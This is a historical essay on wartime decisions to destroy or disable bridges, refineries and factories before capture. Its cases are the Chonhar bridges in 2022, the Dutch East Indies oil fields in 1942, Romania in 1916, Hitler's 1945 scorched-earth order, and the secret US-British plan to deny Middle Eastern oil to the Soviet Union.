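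After Mülheim, German officers knew that they could face a court martial for losing a bridge too early or too late. Kamenir writes that this made those at other bridges anxious about both. Under the threshold for acting, p* = C / (C + L), an officer who expects the same punishment for either mistake has C equal to L, so he should fire only when he thinks the threat more likely than not. But if losing the bridge to the enemy would be nine times as bad for his country as blowing it needlessly, his country should want him to fire at 10%. Harsh punishment for both errors therefore makes the officer weigh his own losses instead of his country's, which doesn't improve his judgement. It also gives him a strong reason to get somebody else's order on paper first. That may be why Bratge waited for the exact wording, although he was also following the rules.

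### The crossings from Crimea

Russia invaded southern Ukraine from occupied Crimea early on 24 February 2022. Its columns drove over the bridges at Chonhar, and many Ukrainians concluded that a traitor had removed the mines. Ukrainska Pravda's *Reconstructing chronology of how Ukraine's Armed Forces prepared to defend the south* (2023) draws on interviews with the commanders, engineers and marines involved, who all deny that this happened.

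Three roads lead out of Crimea. The one through Chonhar crosses two road bridges, with a railway bridge nearby. The other two run over land, through the Kalanchak and Chaplynka checkpoints, so even a perfect demolition at Chonhar would have left them open. The army could not lay anti-tank mines on these roads because civilians used them every day. In Ukrainska Pravda's *Major General Andrii Sokolov was in charge of the defence* (2023), the commander in the south says that explosives for the two roads were in storage, but that his superiors had to give the order to lay them and never did.

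| Crossing | Preparation before 24 February | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two road bridges at Chonhar | Charges in place | Three attempts to fire, no explosion |
| Railway bridge at Chonhar | Charges in place | Charges exploded, bridge stood |
| Four dams along the border | Charges in place | Marines blew three, one with little damage |
| Henichesk bridge | Explosives on trailers in a nearby village | Partly destroyed, at the cost of a marine's life |
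| Canal bridges further inland | Charges removed by 2018 and stored | Troops destroyed some, Russians reached others first |
| Dnipro crossings at Antonivka and Nova Kakhovka | None | Russians captured both |

The evidence that Chonhar was mined is fairly good. Engineers checked the devices twice a month and signed a logbook, most recently on 15 February, and in autumn 2021 they had replaced the explosive component of every mine. RBC-Ukraine reported that the General Staff also says the bridge was mined. But the logbook and the testimony come largely from people who might be blamed in an investigation, and an inspection nine days before the invasion cannot show that a firing circuit would survive a bombardment.

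The canal bridges are a clearer case of a safety precaution that led to failure. Sokolov explains that an army can't leave a mined bridge unguarded among civilians. Ukraine needed the guards for the war in the east, so it removed the charges and put them in a depot at Chaplynka, close to the border. This avoided a small daily risk of an accident but caused a long delay when the invasion began. Sokolov ordered his troops to fetch the charges, and they had time to destroy only some of the bridges.

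### The attempt to fire at Chonhar

Ivan Sestryvatovskyi, a marine sergeant major, was to fire the charges at the two road bridges. Euromaidan Press' *Returned Ukrainian POW says he tried to blow up bridge to Crimea* gives his account. The order was to come from the commander of his position, who needed one from higher command. At about 03:00, he and his commander opened sealed envelopes containing instructions for connecting the devices and connected them. In NATO's terms, they moved the bridges from "safe" to "armed". Mortar fire began at about 04:30, the radios were dead, and his commander was busy getting men into position.

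Vadym Rymarenko, the battalion's commander, told Ukrainska Pravda that in such a case the men at the bridges were to fire the charges on their own authority. Sestryvatovskyi says he tried after ten minutes, which would be about 04:40, some twenty minutes before the signal for full-scale aggression reached the defenders. Ukrainska Pravda's narrative places the attempt after the signal. Either way, he used his authority to fire, which Belgium's sergeants on the Albert Canal had been too slow to do, but the equipment failed. He checked and reconnected the wires and tried twice more.

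Sestryvatovskyi suspects either saboteurs or mortar fragments that cut the wires. The engineers who laid the charges say that shelling often damages firing circuits this way, and Sokolov is sure that Russian rocket artillery was deliberately clearing the minefields at the time. These explanations are plausible but untested. None of the men describes a second way of firing the charges, such as the cord at Remagen, and a volunteer would have had to use any such backup under bombardment.

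At Henichesk, further from the border, the army had not placed explosives on the bridge because it could not guard the bridge around the clock. During the invasion, a marine named Vitalii Skakun brought explosives and blew up the bridge, but died in the explosion. Rymarenko heard that a wire had broken and that, once Skakun had reconnected it, it was too short for him to get clear. Sokolov believes Russian fire set off the charges. Because the explosives were brought that day, their wiring was not exposed to the opening bombardment.

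One commander concluded that an army should destroy its bridges in advance when it probably cannot hold the enemy back, and Sokolov agrees that it must do so before the enemy can fire on them. But on 23 February Ukraine had no martial law, and its government was publicly playing down the danger of invasion. Russian aircraft had often taken off and then returned. When the shelling started, Sokolov himself at first thought it was a staged provocation against a chemical plant. Blowing up the Chonhar bridges the day before would have cut a civilian route in peacetime and perhaps given Russia a pretext.

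Destroying the bridges would also have helped less than the public argument suggests. Sestryvatovskyi thinks it would have delayed the Russians by about an hour and a half, until they built pontoons. The Ukrainian defenders could have used the time, since most of the brigade that formed the second line never reached its positions, but they had only about 1,500 to 1,600 combat troops in the whole area.

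The bridges over the Dnipro would have been a much bigger obstacle, but nobody had mined them. Sokolov says that the defence plan assigned the river to another formation, though he doesn't know which, and that he had no explosives for the bridges. His troops and civilians fleeing west also needed the Antonivka bridge. Russian helicopter troops seized it on the first day, and a Ukrainian brigade had to fight its way back across.

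Near Kyiv, Ukrainian troops destroyed bridges in time. In the first days of the invasion they blew up road crossings over the River Irpin, north-west of the capital, including the Romanivka bridge between the town of Irpin and Kyiv, and flooded part of the valley. Russian airborne troops had landed nearby at Hostomel, but the main columns still had to come down from Belarus. Nobody doubted by then that there was a war, and engineers had time to work before those columns arrived. At Chonhar, the bombardment was the first firm evidence of invasion, and quite possibly it also broke the circuit. The difference was probably due more to time than to competence. The demolitions near Kyiv also made it harder for civilians to escape from Irpin, who had to cross on planks beneath the broken bridge.

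### What investigators have found

Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigation opened a case in April 2022. It concerned possible negligence, in particular whether the southern command had failed to mine everything it should have, according to Lukashova (2023) in *Ukraine's State Bureau of Investigations reveals how it investigates rapid occupation*. She named Sokolov and his superior, Lieutenant General Naiev, as possible key figures. Investigators questioned Sestryvatovskyi, who had been a Russian prisoner until April 2023, only after he had given a newspaper interview, more than a year into the case. Defence minister Oleksii Reznikov said a proper inquiry would follow victory, according to The Odessa Journal.

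About three years in, 112.ua's *Occupation of Southern Ukraine* reported that the bureau had questioned more than 500 people, commissioned eight expert examinations and reviewed commanders' telephone records. It suspected nobody of treason in the south. Prosecutors had separately accused some security service officials of treason, and a regional politician alleged that one of them, Ihor Sadokhin, gave Russia the layout of the minefields. That would be a betrayal, but a different act from removing explosives from a bridge. As of late 2026, there appears to be no public record of a criminal charge against a Ukrainian commander over the Chonhar bridges, or of a court ruling on them. 24 Канал's *Наказав йти з Криму* (2026) reported that in November 2026 Ukraine named Oleksandr Dvornikov, the Russian general who ordered the southern invasion, as a suspect in it.

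It remains in dispute whether the charges were intact that morning, why they didn't go off, and whether anyone was negligent. Omelchenko, a Ukrainian general and fierce critic of President Zelenskyy, calls Sestryvatovskyi the government's scapegoat. The logbook is evidence against the claim that somebody demined the bridges, but it doesn't establish why the charges didn't go off or whether anyone was negligent.

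The best evidence was at the site, which Russia occupied on the first day and investigators could not visit. Ukraine itself later hit the bridges with cruise missiles in June 2023, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Ukrainian forces confirm missile attack on Chonhar Bridge in Crimea* (2023), and stopped the traffic with further strikes three years later. By October 2026 a span of the road bridge had collapsed, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Satellite images show key Russian logistics bridge to Crimea destroyed* (2026). Investigators are unlikely to find much of the original firing circuit after four years of occupation and repeated strikes.

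## East Indies oil in 1942 and German industry in 1945

Engineers can replace a blown bridge with pontoons in a few hours, but they have to repair a wrecked refinery or steelworks. An owner who wrecks one before capture therefore delays the enemy's use of it, and the length of the delay depends on what he destroys and who is left to repair it. If he later recovers the plant, he may find it in ruins. Owners of oil fields and factories had to decide how much to destroy as well as when.

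Japan went to war in 1941 largely for the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. The fields there produced about 180,000 barrels a day in 1940, according to *Oil & War*, a history of fuel in the Second World War. By late 1941 Japan was managing on 75,000 barrels a day. At a White House meeting in July 1940, members of Roosevelt's cabinet discussed whether the wells could be disabled so that Japan would have no reason to attack. The Dutch did prepare to destroy their oil, but this failed to deter the Japanese, who planned to arrive too suddenly for the demolitions to succeed and sent oil technicians in with the troops.

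### Oil workers as demolition crews

Tarakan, a small island off north-east Borneo, produced six million barrels of oil a year, which ships could burn unrefined. The colonial army decided as early as 1923 to station an infantry company there to cover the destruction of the wells if there was a surprise attack, according to *De strijd op het eiland Tarakan in januari 1942*, a Dutch military account. By 1942 the garrison had grown to 1,365 men. According to Nortier's *Tarakan januari 1942*, its orders were to guarantee the demolition at any cost.

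The demolition party consisted of 30 army engineers and about 40 employees of the oil company BPM, a Royal Dutch Shell subsidiary, whom the army had put into uniform. The BPM employees knew which parts of the plant mattered. British and American planners also turned to oil company staff when they prepared to deny Middle Eastern oil after 1949.

The garrison was originally meant to escape to the Borneo mainland once the wells were destroyed, but in mid-1941 the high command told it to hold the airfield for as long as possible. The airfield turned out to be too small for bombers, and by late December bomb damage had made it useless even to Dutch fighters, but the order stood. About 6,000 Japanese soldiers landed on the night of 10–11 January 1942. The wells were already destroyed and the tanks on fire, according to Indische Kamparchieven, a Dutch archive of the wartime camps. The denial plan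 had worked, but the garrison had no way out and surrendered on 12 January.

Balikpapan, on Borneo's east coast, was a much bigger target. Its refinery stretched three and a half kilometres along the harbour, had about 160 storage tanks, and produced 1.2 million tons of products a year from crude that arrived by pipeline. The colonial army's official account, *De strijd in Oost-Borneo in de maanden januari, februari en maart 1942*, describes a demolition detachment of 20 regular soldiers, which conscripts could bring up to 150. The army called up its conscripts on 8 December 1941, armed them, and sent most of them back to work because the Allies needed the refinery at full output. The company's men therefore had to keep the plant running until the last day and then help destroy it.

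The plan allowed three hours to demolish the refinery and eight for the nearby oil field at Sambodja. To meet the three-hour limit, the engineers had placed charges in advance and arranged to fire some of them electrically, but their exercises showed that a thorough job would take much longer. In late December, as the danger of a parachute attack grew, the commander moved the demolition crews into quarters beside their targets.

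### The ultimatum at Balikpapan

At about 07:30 on 20 January, a Dutch flying boat brought in two officers whom the Japanese had captured on Tarakan. One of them, Colijn, was also the oil company's manager there. The Japanese had sent them south by motor boat with an ultimatum for the commander at Balikpapan: if the Dutch carried out any demolitions there, the Japanese would kill every European they captured. On the way, the two officers had caught the attention of the flying boat's crew and talked their way aboard.

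The two officers also brought news that a strong fleet could be off Balikpapan the next morning. The commander, Lieutenant-Colonel van den Hoogenband, rejected the ultimatum and ordered the demolitions to begin at once. Sergeant Crauwels at Vroenhoven had lost minutes to an unanswered telephone call. Van den Hoogenband had better evidence and most of a day to act, but he still chose not to take time to ask headquarters on Java for permission.

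The crews were at work by 09:00 and finished at about 18:00, so the three-hour job took nine. This was despite a head start, as headquarters had ordered them two days earlier to begin ruining the boilers, which took some 30 hours. Over the next two days, the regular soldiers found and dealt with several tanks whose charges nobody had fired. They had time only because the Japanese fleet was late. Dutch lookouts reported it at around noon on 23 January, and the first Japanese troops came ashore that night.

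The demolition also badly weakened the defence. Most of the garrison's telephone lines ran through the oil company's exchange, which the crews had destroyed along with the power station. The commander had to direct scattered troops by sending officers out with messages in a town without lights. Smoke from the burning tanks over the bay was too thick for the largest searchlights to penetrate, and Japanese motor boats full of soldiers came in behind it and up the creeks. This may not have changed the outcome, since the attackers were far stronger. But the army had relied on the plant it meant to blow up for its own communications, and the official account suggests that nobody had provided enough radios to replace the telephones.

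The Japanese carried out their threat in late February. The Gisborne Herald's *Japanese Massacre* (1946), a New Zealand newspaper report, summarises Dutch sailor Joseph Van Amstel's testimony to the Tokyo war crimes tribunal. He said the Japanese drove the Europeans of Balikpapan into the sea and shot those who did not drown, because the Dutch had not handed over the refinery intact. He put the dead at about 100, including three priests. Other lists of the dead total just under 80 and include hospital patients.

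Most of the people who died had no say in the decision to blow up the refinery. The official account treats the rejection of the threat as a matter of course, and it is hard to see how a commander could have given in, since the same threat would then have protected every oil field in the Indies. But the Dutch had some control over how many people could be taken hostage. The army and the company had encouraged European families to leave, and nearly all the women and children had reached Java by the end of December. The hospital patients and their doctor stayed, and so did many of the men who had carried out the demolition.

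The company's technicians could also rebuild what they had wrecked, so the Dutch wanted them out before the Japanese could force them to do it. But the evacuation was planned less thoroughly than the demolition. The crews crossed the bay exhausted and set off too late. Flying boats took about half of the demolition personnel to Java, but only a few of the rest reached safety overland.

### Parachutists at Palembang

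More than half of the Indies' oil came from the fields around Palembang, in southern Sumatra. Two refineries stood on the river near the town, at Pladjoe and Sungai Gerong. The Dutch had been preparing demolitions for two years. But Palembang had less warning because nobody thought the Japanese would bypass Singapore, according to the Evening Post's *Biggest in History* (1942), a New Zealand report from that week.

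On the morning of 14 February, the day before Singapore surrendered, about 360 Japanese parachutists came down near Palembang. The defending fighter planes were away looking for an invasion convoy. About 260 of the parachutists attacked the main airfield, and the other 100 landed at the refineries. *Oil & War* describes how they took the Pladjoe refinery almost without a fight. At Sungai Gerong, a Dutch platoon held them off long enough for others to fire the charges and destroy much of the refining equipment.

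British and Dutch reinforcements fought their way back into Pladjoe that afternoon and killed or drove off the parachutists. This gave them a second chance to destroy the refinery, just as the Belgians had a day to deal with their lost bridges on the Albert Canal, but they made little use of the chance. The next day more parachutists landed, the convoy was approaching, and the Allied command ordered everyone out of southern Sumatra.

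Newspapers wrongly reported that the demolition at Palembang was a complete success. Evening Post's *Ruin at Palembang* (1942) described squads smashing everything in the refineries, and claimed that the long pipeline was destroyed and nothing was left intact. When the Japanese looked more closely, they found far less damage than they had first believed, and the pipelines still worked. Burning storage tanks make any demolition look thorough from a distance. Burning them denies the enemy the oil inside, but refining depends on other equipment.

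### How long the oil was out of use

*Oil & War* draws on the US Strategic Bombing Survey's post-war study of Japanese oil, and its restart dates show how much the results varied.

| Refinery | Demolition | Captured | Back in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutong, northern Borneo | British demolitions in the area, complete six days before the first landing | December 1941 | After more than two years of rebuilding |
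| Balikpapan | Nine hours' work, three days before the fleet appeared | January 1942 | Limited output by September 1942 |
| Sungai Gerong | Done during the parachute attack | February 1942 | January 1943 |
| Pladjoe | Little damage | February 1942 | About three months later |

Time to work undisturbed clearly helped at Lutong, but it doesn't explain everything. The men at Sungai Gerong had a few hours under attack and put their refinery out of action for eleven months. At Balikpapan the crews had all day, and the Japanese were processing some crude again after eight. The difference seems to lie in what they hit. The essential equipment at Sungai Gerong suffered more, while at Balikpapan the Japanese had to replace pumps, instruments and similar items but could use the rest. (They may also have put more effort into one site than another, so the dates are only a rough measure of damage.)

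Output across the Indies as a whole reached 70% of the pre-war level a year after the first captures, and averaged 136,000 barrels a day in 1943, or 76% of the 1940 figure. Figures for the first weeks of occupation are less firm, but with so many plants damaged, output must have been close to zero. If it rose steadily from zero to 70% over the first year, Japan went without about 43 million barrels, equal to eight months of pre-war production. That is a fair estimate of what the denial achieved. It is probably generous, because even undamaged fields would have taken time to restart under new management.

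The amount of oil Japan got from the East Indies depended mainly on Palembang, in Sumatra. Tarakan supplied roughly 9% of the region's oil and Balikpapan about 13%, so Japan would still have had more than three-quarters of the output if the Dutch had destroyed both permanently. Sumatra alone gave Japan 88,000 barrels a day in 1943. The Dutch did their most careful demolition at Tarakan and Balikpapan, which mattered much less than Palembang, where parachutists arrived before the demolition was finished.

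Japan had also stockpiled oil in case of a gap in supply. In September 1941 it held about 50 million barrels, enough for some 22 months at its reduced rate of consumption, though fighting would use them faster. The denial lasted about a year, so it ended before the stockpile ran out. To do serious harm by itself, it would have had to outlast Japan's reserves. In 1943 Prime Minister Tojo declared the oil problem solved.

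He was wrong because Japan lost the tankers that carried the oil. Of the 136,000 barrels a day in 1943, only 40,000 went to Japan, and the forces and industries in the region used the rest. Allied submarines, aircraft and mines sank 23 large tankers that year and 131 the next. By early 1945 Japan had lost its oil supply, although most of the wells and refineries had been working again for two years.

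Of Japan's shortages, the lack of skilled oil workers did most to make the demolitions effective. On 8 May 1942 an American submarine sank the liner *Taiyo Maru*, which was carrying oil specialists south to restart the fields, and about 780 of them drowned. The Bombing Survey called this a severe blow. Japan still sent 4,000 oil workers to the Indies in 1942, which took 70% of the labour from its own oil industry. Some of the delay that appears to result from the Dutch demolitions was therefore due to the sinking. The shortage also makes the failure to evacuate the Balikpapan technicians look more serious, since the Japanese most needed people like them.

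### Romania in 1916

The British had tried something similar a generation earlier, with much less preparation. Romania joined the Allies in 1916, and German armies soon advanced on its oil fields around Ploiești. Germany had bought most of Romania's oil before the war, as 1914-1918-online notes, and badly wanted it back. According to Europe Centenary, the War Office sent Lieutenant-Colonel John Norton-Griffiths alone. He reached Bucharest on 18 November. Two days later the British minister asked the Romanian government to authorise destroying its wells, refineries and stocks, and promised that the Allies would pay compensation after the war.

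The government reluctantly agreed, and the Germans arrived about two weeks later. In that time, according to GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil*, Norton-Griffiths and his helpers plugged more than 1,500 wells and destroyed 70 refineries. The German general Ludendorff conceded that they had been very thorough.

*The destruction of the Romanian oil wells in 1916* (2009) dates the restart to the spring of 1917 and puts that year's output at a third of the 1916 level. *Romanian oil industry 1911 1916* (2012) gives 3,721,000 barrels for 1917. That is about 510,000 tons, or 27% of the 1912 peak of nearly 1.9 million tons recorded in *The Petroleum Situation in Roumania*. GEO ExPro's figure of a three-quarters fall fits if measured from that peak. These sources are thin, but they roughly agree.

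The average over the first full year of occupation was therefore about a third of the earlier level, close to the 35% implied by a steady recovery in the Indies. Geologists and engineers at Steaua Română, one of the largest companies, knew the fields well and also helped the Germans restore them.

The damage lasted far longer for Romania than for Germany. The Germans had some oil within months and left in 1918, but Romanian production did not regain its pre-war level for another six years, partly because of poor transport and weak demand. The Romanians' reluctance looks sensible, since they bore the long-run harm. The British had requested the demolition, and it is easier to recommend a thorough one when the harm falls on someone else.

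### Paralysis instead of destruction

German officials in 1944 and 1945 had a way to limit such losses. As the fronts moved back towards Germany, they used graded measures in threatened districts. They evacuated workers, stocks and machines that could still be moved, and paralysed what had to stay. Destruction was the last grade. To paralyse a plant, they removed a few essential parts that were hard to replace, then hid them or took them to the rear. They left the buildings and heavy machinery in place. An owner who came back with the parts could restart quickly, whereas a captor would first have to make or find new ones.

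Balikpapan gives some idea of how well paralysis might work against a capable enemy. The Japanese needed eight months there, largely to replace the sort of equipment that a paralysis plan would have removed. The Dutch might have gained much of that delay by unbolting the parts and shipping them away. Shipping them away would have been essential, because paralysis fails if the enemy captures the parts or can take replacements from a similar plant.

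Suppose paralysis keeps a factory out of enemy use for four months and destruction for twelve. If the war will last another year, destruction denies the enemy eight more months of production, which may justify losing the factory. If the war has only three months left, both measures deny the enemy the same amount of production, and an owner who chose destruction has lost a factory and gained nothing over paralysis. The owner's loss also continues after the war, when the enemy would no longer have benefited from the plant. The case for paralysis is therefore strong near the end of a war, and by early 1945 most German industrialists could see that the end was near.

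During the retreats of 1944, Albert Speer, the armaments minister, argued for paralysing factories rather than destroying them. Hitler insisted that Germany would soon recapture the lost ground, and Speer said it would then need the factories there in working order. Officials could therefore spare a plant without admitting that they expected to lose the war.

### The order of 19 March 1945

Hitler rejected that argument twelve days after the Americans took the bridge at Remagen. In his order on "destruction measures in the Reich territory", reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *Hitlers „Verbrannte Erde“-Befehl (Nero-Befehl)*, he called it a mistake to think that Germany could leave installations intact, or paralyse them only briefly, and use them again after recapturing them. He wrote that the enemy would leave nothing but scorched earth when it retreated. He therefore ordered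 the destruction of all transport, communications, industrial and supply installations that the enemy could use. Military commanders were responsible for destroying the transport and communications network, and the Gauleiter, the Nazi party's regional leaders, for destroying industry and utilities.

Hitler in effect set C, the cost of needless destruction, at nearly zero in the threshold C / (C + L). He assumed that the enemy would wreck a power station anyway, so Germany would lose nothing by blowing it up first. Given that assumption, almost any chance that the enemy might use the station would justify destroying it. But the assumption was absurd, because Germany was not going to drive the Allies out, and they had no reason to wreck a country they were about to occupy. He also left out the people who would need water, coal and bread from those installations the following week.

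Eleven days later, on 30 March, Hitler partly relented and signed an implementing order that Speer had drafted. It kept the principle of destruction but accepted that lasting paralysis could serve the same purpose in industry. Plants were to keep producing until the last possible moment, even at the risk of capture, and Speer's ministry was to carry out the measures. On 7 April a further order extended paralysis to much of the transport and communications network, but not to bridges important to military operations.

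Hitler nominally kept the authority to order demolitions, but the detailed instructions now came from Speer, a minister who didn't want the plan carried out. German History in Documents and Images concludes that Speer had all the destruction measures routed through his ministry and, working with the armed forces and the civil administration, largely prevented them. The wording of the orders also helped, because a works manager told to keep producing until the enemy was at the gate could do so until it was too late to destroy anything. If he removed a few small parts and reported the plant paralysed, nobody was likely to check.

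He needed that cover because a tribunal had just condemned the officers from Remagen, and a manager who openly refused to destroy his works risked being shot as a saboteur. The amended order allowed him to do almost nothing and claim to be obeying it.

### Speer's version and what is left of it

For the rest of his life, Speer presented himself as the hero of this story. At the Nuremberg trial and later in his memoirs, he described touring the front to win over generals and Gauleiter, having explosives hidden in the Ruhr mines, and arming factory guards against demolition squads. Many West Germans came to believe that he had saved the basis of their post-war economy. He had strong reasons to encourage this belief, since he was on trial for his life in 1946 and selling books afterwards.

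Historians have since corrected this picture. On 18 March 1945, the day before Hitler's order, Speer sent him a memorandum proposing to commit every available man to a last defence on the Rhine and the Oder. Speer wanted to save factories, but he was also willing to prolong the war. The paralysis policy of 1944 had also served the war effort, because its stated purpose was to restart arms production after a reconquest.

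Many others besides Speer protected German industry from demolition. Firms were already preparing for the peace, and protected their machinery and core staff for their own reasons. Officers, mayors and groups of workers stopped demolitions without waiting for a minister, sometimes at the risk of their lives. Speer did make a real contribution by obtaining the amended order, which someone without access to Hitler could not have done. But some of the demolitions he claimed to have prevented would not have happened anyway, because the people on the spot had no intention of carrying them out.

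### Why some crews obeyed and others refused

Army engineers continued to blow up bridges until the last days of the war, because a destroyed bridge could still delay the tanks chasing them. People refused the order mainly at factories, mines and utilities, where those who would have had to destroy a plant couldn't see what good it would do and expected to depend on the plant after the surrender.

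The crews at Balikpapan included the same kind of people, oil company employees who destroyed their own workplace even though the Japanese had threatened to kill them for it. They had some reasons that the Germans lacked. The war was only weeks old for them, they expected their oil to fuel the enemy's ships, and most of their families were already on Java. They had also rehearsed the job, under officers who were on site.

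Germany's population was clearly better off because so many managers, officials and soldiers refused to carry out Hitler's order. He had the authority to give it, but it was a terrible order, and their reluctance prevented much of the harm. But a government cannot ensure that its people are reluctant only when its orders are bad. If a refinery's staff privately think the war is lost, they may spare the refinery even when the enemy really does need the oil. No test of the firing circuits could reveal this failure on demand, and drills might not either, because the staff lose nothing by rehearsing a demolition. Hitler's order also came with almost no explanation beyond a claim that few of its recipients believed, whereas Van den Hoogenband's crews could see for themselves why he wanted the refinery destroyed.

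## The secret plan to deny Middle East oil, 1949 to the early 1960s

In January 1949, President Truman approved a plan to deny Middle Eastern oil to the Soviet Union. If Soviet troops invaded, oil company employees were to disable the installations before they left. The plan lacked two advantages present at Balikpapan, where uniformed oil workers wrecked the refinery in a colony that their own government ruled. The employees in the Middle East were civilians, and the United States governed none of the countries concerned. It also kept the plan from their governments.

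The secret policy was called NSC 26/2, after its file number at the National Security Council, the body that advises the president on defence and foreign policy. Communists had just seized power in Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was blockading Berlin. According to Unredacted's *Britain Considered Nuking Middle East Oil Fields if USSR Invaded, Documents Show* (2016), American diplomats and intelligence officers in Iran assumed that the Soviet army wanted the Gulf states and their oil. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had concluded that the Allies could not expect to hold the oil fields against a determined attack. The danger to the fields was public knowledge. The New York Herald Tribune's *Aramco Admits U.S. Might Lose Arab Oil in War* (1948) reported that a Senate committee and the oil companies agreed that the Arabian fields would probably be useless to America in a war with the Soviet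 Union.

The National Security Council's *Demolition and Abandonment of Oil Facilities and Fields in the Middle East* (1948), the first version of the policy, sets out the reasoning. A Soviet army would need to capture the refineries and loading terminals intact to use the oil for military operations, even if every well still flowed. Preparations would cost little. But America and its allies needed the same oil to fight a major war, so the plan was a last resort for when there was no reasonable chance of keeping a field. The Council also noted that the United States had no right under international law to enter a friendly country in peacetime and destroy its resources without its consent.

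Truman approved the second version, the National Security Council's *Removal and Demolition of Oil Facilities, Equipment and Supplies* (1948). It kept the last-resort rule and added paralysis (removing key parts) alongside demolition.

### What the plans covered

In 1951 the United States and Britain divided the countries between them. The National Security Council's *Sixth Progress Report on NSC 26 Series* (1953) describes how far each plan had got by early 1953.

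| Country | Planning government | Who would carry out the plan | Position in early 1953 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | United States | Volunteers from the oil company Aramco | Explosives in place, but the company had stopped planning |
| Bahrain | United States | Company volunteers | Plan complete, explosives on their way |
| Kuwait | United States | Company volunteers | Plan complete, explosives not yet shipped |
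| Qatar | United States | Company volunteers | No finished plan |
| Iraq | Britain | Army engineers, with enlisted company staff | Plan ready, but the troops had to be flown or driven in |
| Iran | Britain | Air force | Ground plan abandoned |

Aramco, the Arabian American Oil Company, belonged to four American oil companies. Its plan covered the producing areas, the refinery and the Trans-Arabian Pipeline. The American plans were selective. The company's engineers chose equipment whose loss would keep an enemy from restarting a plant for 6 to 12 months, about as long as the Japanese had needed to restart Balikpapan and Sungai Gerong. A shorter list named the targets to destroy first if time was short.

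The British planned to destroy the refineries, power houses and pumping stations completely. They made no allowance for later repair because they expected the Soviet army to wreck whatever was left before it gave up Iraq. Their expectation was plausible, since a retreating Soviet army would have been leaving the oil to its enemies.

The explosives had to be near the plant, so under NSC 26/2, the companies were to bring them in gradually, in amounts that would not arouse suspicion. Accounts differ on how well this worked. Everly and Crumpley (1996), in *Truman OK'd sabotage plot*, interviewed Parker Hart, who became American consul general at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia in 1949. He remembered Central Intelligence Agency technicians burying perhaps a few crates in the desert, then realising that they could never hide large quantities from the Bedouin. L. T. Weathers, who coordinated the plan for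 Aramco, remembered plenty of explosives. The 1953 report supports Weathers, since by then three oil-field magazines held enough for the producing areas and the refinery. Hart had left in August 1951, so both men may have been right about their own time. The pipeline stations had no explosives because the planners thought storing them there was too likely to give the plan away.

### Who could give the order

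The US Secretary of State could order the plan carried out on the president's behalf, while in Britain the decision belonged to ministers. Under the 1951 agreement, the two governments would consult, and then the one whose nationals held the largest financial interest in an oil company would give the order for that company. The government that planned a demolition was therefore not always the one that ordered it. In Kuwait, for example, the Americans supervised the plan, but the British decided whether to carry it out.

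Bahrain had the reverse arrangement, and the message had a longer route. The Secretary of State would tell the American consul general at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, who would tell the British Political Resident, Britain's senior representative in the Gulf. The Resident would then act on the order. This procedure was more complicated than anything a NATO engineer faced at a bridge, and it required one government to pass the order to another.

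In London in September 1952, American and British officials tried to improve the procedure. They recommended that each government seek the other's agreement and that both make the procedure as simple as possible. These aims conflict, because getting a second government's agreement takes time. The British warned that a Soviet advance into Iraq might leave no time for consultation. They wanted to give the authority to a commander in the region once the two governments had consulted, but the Americans doubted that they should delegate it. The declassified parts of the record mention no emergency authority for anyone at an oil field if the message failed to arrive.

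The officials also wanted technical advisers on hand for whoever made the decision. As the military situation changed, it might be better to destroy some installations early and others late, and a minister could not make that choice without knowing what each part of the plant did.

### Employees as a demolition force

The 1948 policy relied on company employees because they knew the plant. Aramco was to form a demolition organisation, mostly from its American staff, under a chief and a deputy. An American official at Dhahran would check that it had its materials and proper training, a job given to Hart. A State Department official briefed him at a Washington club, and he had a special telephone line to Washington for this work.

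The companies helped to write the plans but refused to form the organisations. Their right to extract oil came from concessions granted by the local rulers, and they feared losing these if the plan became public. They also believed that their employment contracts gave them no right to order staff to destroy the plant. None of the four companies in the American area would accept responsibility for carrying out the denial.

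The State Department therefore turned to volunteers. On the day of the operation, a government representative would ask employees to come forward as individuals, and they would learn their tasks only after volunteering. Aramco thought the work on its surface installations would take 48 hours, including 24 to brief the men. The Bahrain Petroleum Company (Bapco) made its plan detailed enough for 100 men with no earlier briefing to carry out in 24 to 48 hours. The State Department conceded that volunteers might be less effective than trained crews. There might also be too few of them. If half of those asked agreed to stay, Bapco would need 200 suitable men in Bahrain that day, and nobody could find out the true proportion beforehand without revealing the plan.

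At the London talks, the Americans suggested preparing three letters for the companies. The first would requisition the property for destruction, the second would instruct employees to act as individuals under government orders, and the third would promise that both governments intended to seek the local ruler's approval. The officials planned to deliver the first two when the demolition order was given and keep the third on file. The Sheikh of Kuwait might therefore have learned that the two governments were seeking his approval when the destruction of his refinery was already under way.

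The companies cared a great deal about the wording. Gulf Oil wanted the phrase "requisitioned for destruction", because of a precedent from the Philippines in the Second World War, while Bapco preferred "commandeered". They also wanted an officer in the company's office at the time, because they thought an order from a field commander would strengthen their claims for compensation. The British said only that their government would consider compensation after the war. The plan's legal basis was weakest in Saudi Arabia, where Washington had most at stake, because the United States had no power to requisition anything there. Britain's agreements with the oil companies in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar let it take control of installations in an emergency.

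The volunteers would be the last British and American staff to leave, and the companies said they could not guarantee success unless troops protected the men. Neither government was prepared to send troops to the Gulf for this. The Political Resident was responsible for getting British and American citizens as far as the shore. Britain planned to give its volunteers in Iraq temporary commissions, which would at least have given a captured man a claim to be treated as a soldier. When the British asked about the legal position of American civilians, the American delegation had no answer ready and promised one later. The companies' demand for protection seems reasonable given what happened to the technicians at Balikpapan.

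Mike Ameen, a former Marine officer, told Everly and Crumpley about an earlier alternative. He said he belonged to a task force that trained in the United States to demolish the oil facilities of Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, then waited on ships in the region. Marines could rehearse far from any Saudi official and would not have to volunteer on the day of the demolition, but the force left in early 1950.

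### Secrecy against rehearsal

The planners kept the plans secret because a leak would have damaged the defence of the region. Washington and London were about to ask Middle Eastern states to join a common defence, and the British thought Arab governments would not cooperate if they learned of plans that assumed their countries would fall. At a joint meeting in 1950, after discussing whether bombers could finish off the refineries, officials concluded there was "serious doubt" whether they should continue with the demolition plans at all. A State Department analysis that November pointed out that the planners would have to work with the peoples they planned to abandon once those peoples were liberated.

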